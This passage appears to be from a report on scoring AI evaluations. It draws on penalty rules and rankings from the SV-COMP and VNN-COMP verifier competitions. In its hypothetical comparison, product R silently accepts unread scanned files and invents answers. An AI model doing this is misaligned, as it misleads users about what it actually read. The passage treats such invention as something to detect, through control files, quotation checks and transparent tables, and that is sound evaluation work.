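Much harsher penalties are normal in competitions for verifiers, programs that try to prove that software or a neural network has a certain property. SV-COMP tests software verifiers, and VNN-COMP tests neural network verifiers, for instance on whether a slightly altered picture could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out VNN-COMP's rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

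| Result | SV-COMP 2026 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reports that the property holds | +2 | +10 |
| Correctly reports a violation | +1 | +10 |
| Wrongly reports that the property holds | −32 | −150 |
| Wrongly reports a violation | −16 | −150 |
| Gives no answer | 0 | 0 |

In SV-COMP, a wrong answer loses 16 times the points the same answer would have earned if it were right, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 94.1% of the time. In VNN-COMP the ratio is 15 and the threshold is 93.75%. SV-COMP has used its values since 2021, and Beyer's report on the 2024 competition, *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, lists "unknown" as scoring zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same points for VNN-COMP as the 2026 rules.

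Blind guessing loses points under these penalties. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the property held in about 63% of the cases that the winning tool solved. A tool that answered "holds" to all of those cases would lose about 50 points per case on average.

SV-COMP also has a rule against lucky guesses. In many categories, a verifier has to supply a witness, a file of evidence that a separate program can check. If no checker confirms a required witness, the verifier gets no points even when its answer is right. A guess without evidence can then only lose points, however high g is. (This doesn't cover everything. For example, the 2026 rules required no witness for a claim that a program using arrays was correct.)

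A comparison of AI agents could borrow this rule. The evaluator could require each answer to quote its source passage, and could then search the original file for that quotation. R might guess the right rent in a scanned lease, but would be much less likely to guess the wording of the clause. The search would have to tolerate small copying errors, or it would fail some products that had read the file.

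VNN-COMP requires a tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample. It doesn't require proof when a tool reports that a property holds, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proof as a long-term goal. The right answer is usually unknown beforehand, so a false report that a property holds can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One set of tasks includes counterexamples that its designers hid to catch such errors, much as an evaluator puts a known rent in a control file.

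#### What the penalties did to the ranking

NeuralSAT's placing in VNN-COMP 2026 shows how much a ranking depends on the way the organisers add up the points. The tool solved 2,637 cases but gave 94 incorrect results, more than all but one of the other tools, and still came fourth of 13. A plain sum of its points, with 10 added for each solved case and 150 subtracted for each incorrect result, would be 26,370 − 14,100 = 12,270. By the published counts, that would have put it tenth.

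The difference probably arises because VNN-COMP scales the scores on each set of tasks so that the best tool gets 100, then adds up the scaled scores. If most of NeuralSAT's errors were in one or two sets, they would have lowered its total only a little.

Agate, an unfinished tool by a solo developer, gave 955 incorrect results and solved 254 cases. Its points would add up to about −140,000, but its official score was 0, so the organisers evidently didn't let scores go below zero.

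Evaluators should be careful about setting a minimum score of zero for each file type. With that minimum, the penalty still lowers the scores of products that read scans and sometimes make mistakes, but it doesn't lower the score of a product that reads no scans and invents every answer.

### Whether penalties deter useful attempts

One objection to penalties is that they discourage products from trying to answer. Suppose a product can read enough of a faded contract to be right 60% of the time. With p = 1, it gains an average of 0.2 points per answer, so it should try. With VNN-COMP's ratio, it loses an average of 5.4 points per answer, so it should return an error. But a user who can check the answer against the page in a few seconds would rather have the attempt.

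Harsh penalties also magnify mistakes by the grader. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that the agent had completed the task in 10.7% of them. They didn't review any passes, so their audit doesn't show how often the benchmarks gave undeserved points. An agent loses one point for each wrongly failed run if there is no penalty, and 16 points if p = 15. Agate's result may be partly a problem of this kind. VNN-COMP counts a missing counterexample as an incorrect result, and Agate had no confirmed counterexamples, so many of its 955 incorrect results may come from missing or invalid evidence.

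The competitions' results don't show how many useful attempts the penalties prevented, because a tool scores zero whether it withholds an answer or runs out of time.

A good reply to the objection is that the penalty should match the harm of a wrong answer. A false proof that software is safe can be worse than no proof, so it makes sense for SV-COMP to deter a tool that is right only 60% of the time. For an agent that drafts a summary for someone who will check it, a penalty of a third of a point may be enough. If nobody can agree on the harm, the evaluator can publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and reported errors, and readers can apply their own penalty.

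The evaluator can also exempt answers that come with a clear warning. If a product says that it could read only part of a contract and then gives its best guess, the user knows to check. A rule that penalises a product only for answering about an unread file without saying so would not penalise that guess, or P's misreading of a scan. The objection is therefore much stronger against a blanket penalty than against one aimed at silent acceptance.

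### What a comparison should publish

A comparison should report whether each product read each type of file, returned an error saying it couldn't, silently accepted the file unread or wasn't tested on it. The table for P, Q and R might look like this, with invented dates and trial numbers.

| Product | File type | Result | Control trials (read / error or abstention / invented answer) | Dates tested |
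|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Scanned PDF | Read | 10 / 0 / 0 | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Q | Scanned PDF | Honest error | 0 / 10 / 0 | 2–6 November 2026 |
| R | Scanned PDF | Silent acceptance | 0 / 3 / 7 | 2–6 November 2026 |
| R | Old Excel workbook (.xls) | Untested | – | – |

"Untested" needs its own entry because a reader may take a blank cell to mean there was no problem. When Gruenbaum and colleagues checked how realistic their simulated companies were, they similarly reported a check as "not measured" if the company was too small for it. They also reported the share of checks that had run, so a company that passed a few checks couldn't be mistaken for one that had passed them all.

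File type can be too broad a category for recording what a product reads. Zhao and colleagues found that their own parser for Word documents read only the main body of each document and silently left out the rest. It therefore scored zero on the questions about headers and footers in a set of 326 written by Microsoft. After they added the missing parts, its overall score rose from 0.853 to 0.959. A table entry of "Word: read" would have been misleading, so the evaluator should use separate rows for the parts of a file that the benchmark's questions depend on.

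The table also needs the settings for each product, since a different set-up can change the results enough to reverse a ranking. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran existing benchmarks with one shared harness instead of each benchmark's own. On simulated shop tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. A finding that R can't read scans therefore applies only to the interface and tools the evaluator used.

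The cause of each failure is also worth publishing. Banerjee and colleagues exclude failures of the test equipment but keep failures caused by the model, and their reporting rules require the number of each.

The evaluator should publish the rule for using the control results before running any product. For example, a product could count as reading a file type if it gets at least one control right, and as silently accepting the type if it gets none right and invents at least one answer. Answers about a silently accepted type would score zero in the main table, with the raw scores next to the corrected ones, and the product would stay in the comparison with a visible mark.

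Even agreed rules can be unclear. The VNN-COMP organisers finalised their 2026 rules in May, two months before the tools were due, but the rules didn't cover counterexamples in which the tool's listed network output was missing or wrong. The organisers ignored the listed outputs for every tool and recalculated them from the inputs. When a gap like this could change the ranking, the evaluator can publish the result both ways. Kaulen and colleagues did something similar for VNN-COMP 2025, reporting that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place.
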